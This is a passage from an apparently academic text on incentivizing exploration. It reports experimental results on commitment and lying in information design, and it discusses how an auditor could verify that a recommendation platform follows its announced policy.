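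The table shows how much information senders conveyed, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would have made. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless, and 1 means they fully revealed the colour.

| Chance that the announced plan applies | Sender can lie: predicted | Sender can lie: observed | Sender can only withhold: predicted | Sender can only withhold: observed |
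|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders who could lie more informative and senders who could only withhold information less informative. Senders also departed from their announced plans when they could, as the theory predicts. When they could lie and the plan applied 80 per cent of the time, the correlation was 0.43 for their announced plans but only 0.02 for their revisions. Receivers allowed for this. Under full commitment, they guessed red more often the more strongly the announced plan supported it, but when the plan applied only 20 per cent of the time, they largely disregarded it.

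The amounts of information conveyed were further from the theory. With full commitment, senders who could lie should have conveyed as much as senders who could not, but those who could not lie conveyed more than twice as much. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders announced the plan that would have suited them if they had no commitment. A bandit algorithm wouldn't make this mistake by itself, though its designers might. The gap is also a reason to use messages that contain real data, since a principal that cannot fake reviews is likely to convey more than one that can say anything.

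The experiment had no exploration, and the computer enforced the commitment. It shows that people respond to commitment when they know exactly how strong it is, but users of a website have to guess.

### Making a policy checkable

Publishing the code would let experts check the obedience condition, but not whether the site runs that code. Somebody would have to check that by comparing recommendations with the histories they were based on.

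In the two-value example, an auditor could look at 100 finished towns in which arm 1 turned out to be worth 1. The announced policy would have recommended arm 2 in about 67 of them, give or take 5. A principal that always cheated would have recommended it in all 100, and the auditor would spot this at once. Occasional cheating is harder to detect. If the principal cheated in one in ten of the cases where it should have recommended arm 1, the expected number of arm 2 recommendations would rise only from 67 to 70, and the auditor would need about 800 towns to notice reliably. Cheating on that scale does no harm if the announced policy is strict enough to allow for it.

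Some policies leave an auditor less to check. Kalvit and colleagues start Thompson sampling from a set of initial data and prove that those data are enough to make agents want to follow its recommendations, whatever agents do after the data are collected. The auditor would therefore need to check the initial data and the algorithm, but not whether every earlier agent complied.

The policies in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* show agents data instead of recommending arms. A March 2026 revision changed the paper's motivation to stress transparency and rely less on commitment. The principal must still list in advance whose results each agent will see, keep to that list, and leave the results unaltered. An auditor can check this by comparing what an agent saw with the list and the original results, without knowing anyone's prior.

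A model can also do without a principal. In *Designing Social Learning* (2024), each agent decides what to tell later agents, and all of them care about one another's welfare. One version lets agents commit to a way of communicating and another does not. Without commitment, they face the benevolent principal's problem from the restaurant example, because an agent who cares about everyone still to come has a reason to talk the next agent into exploring.
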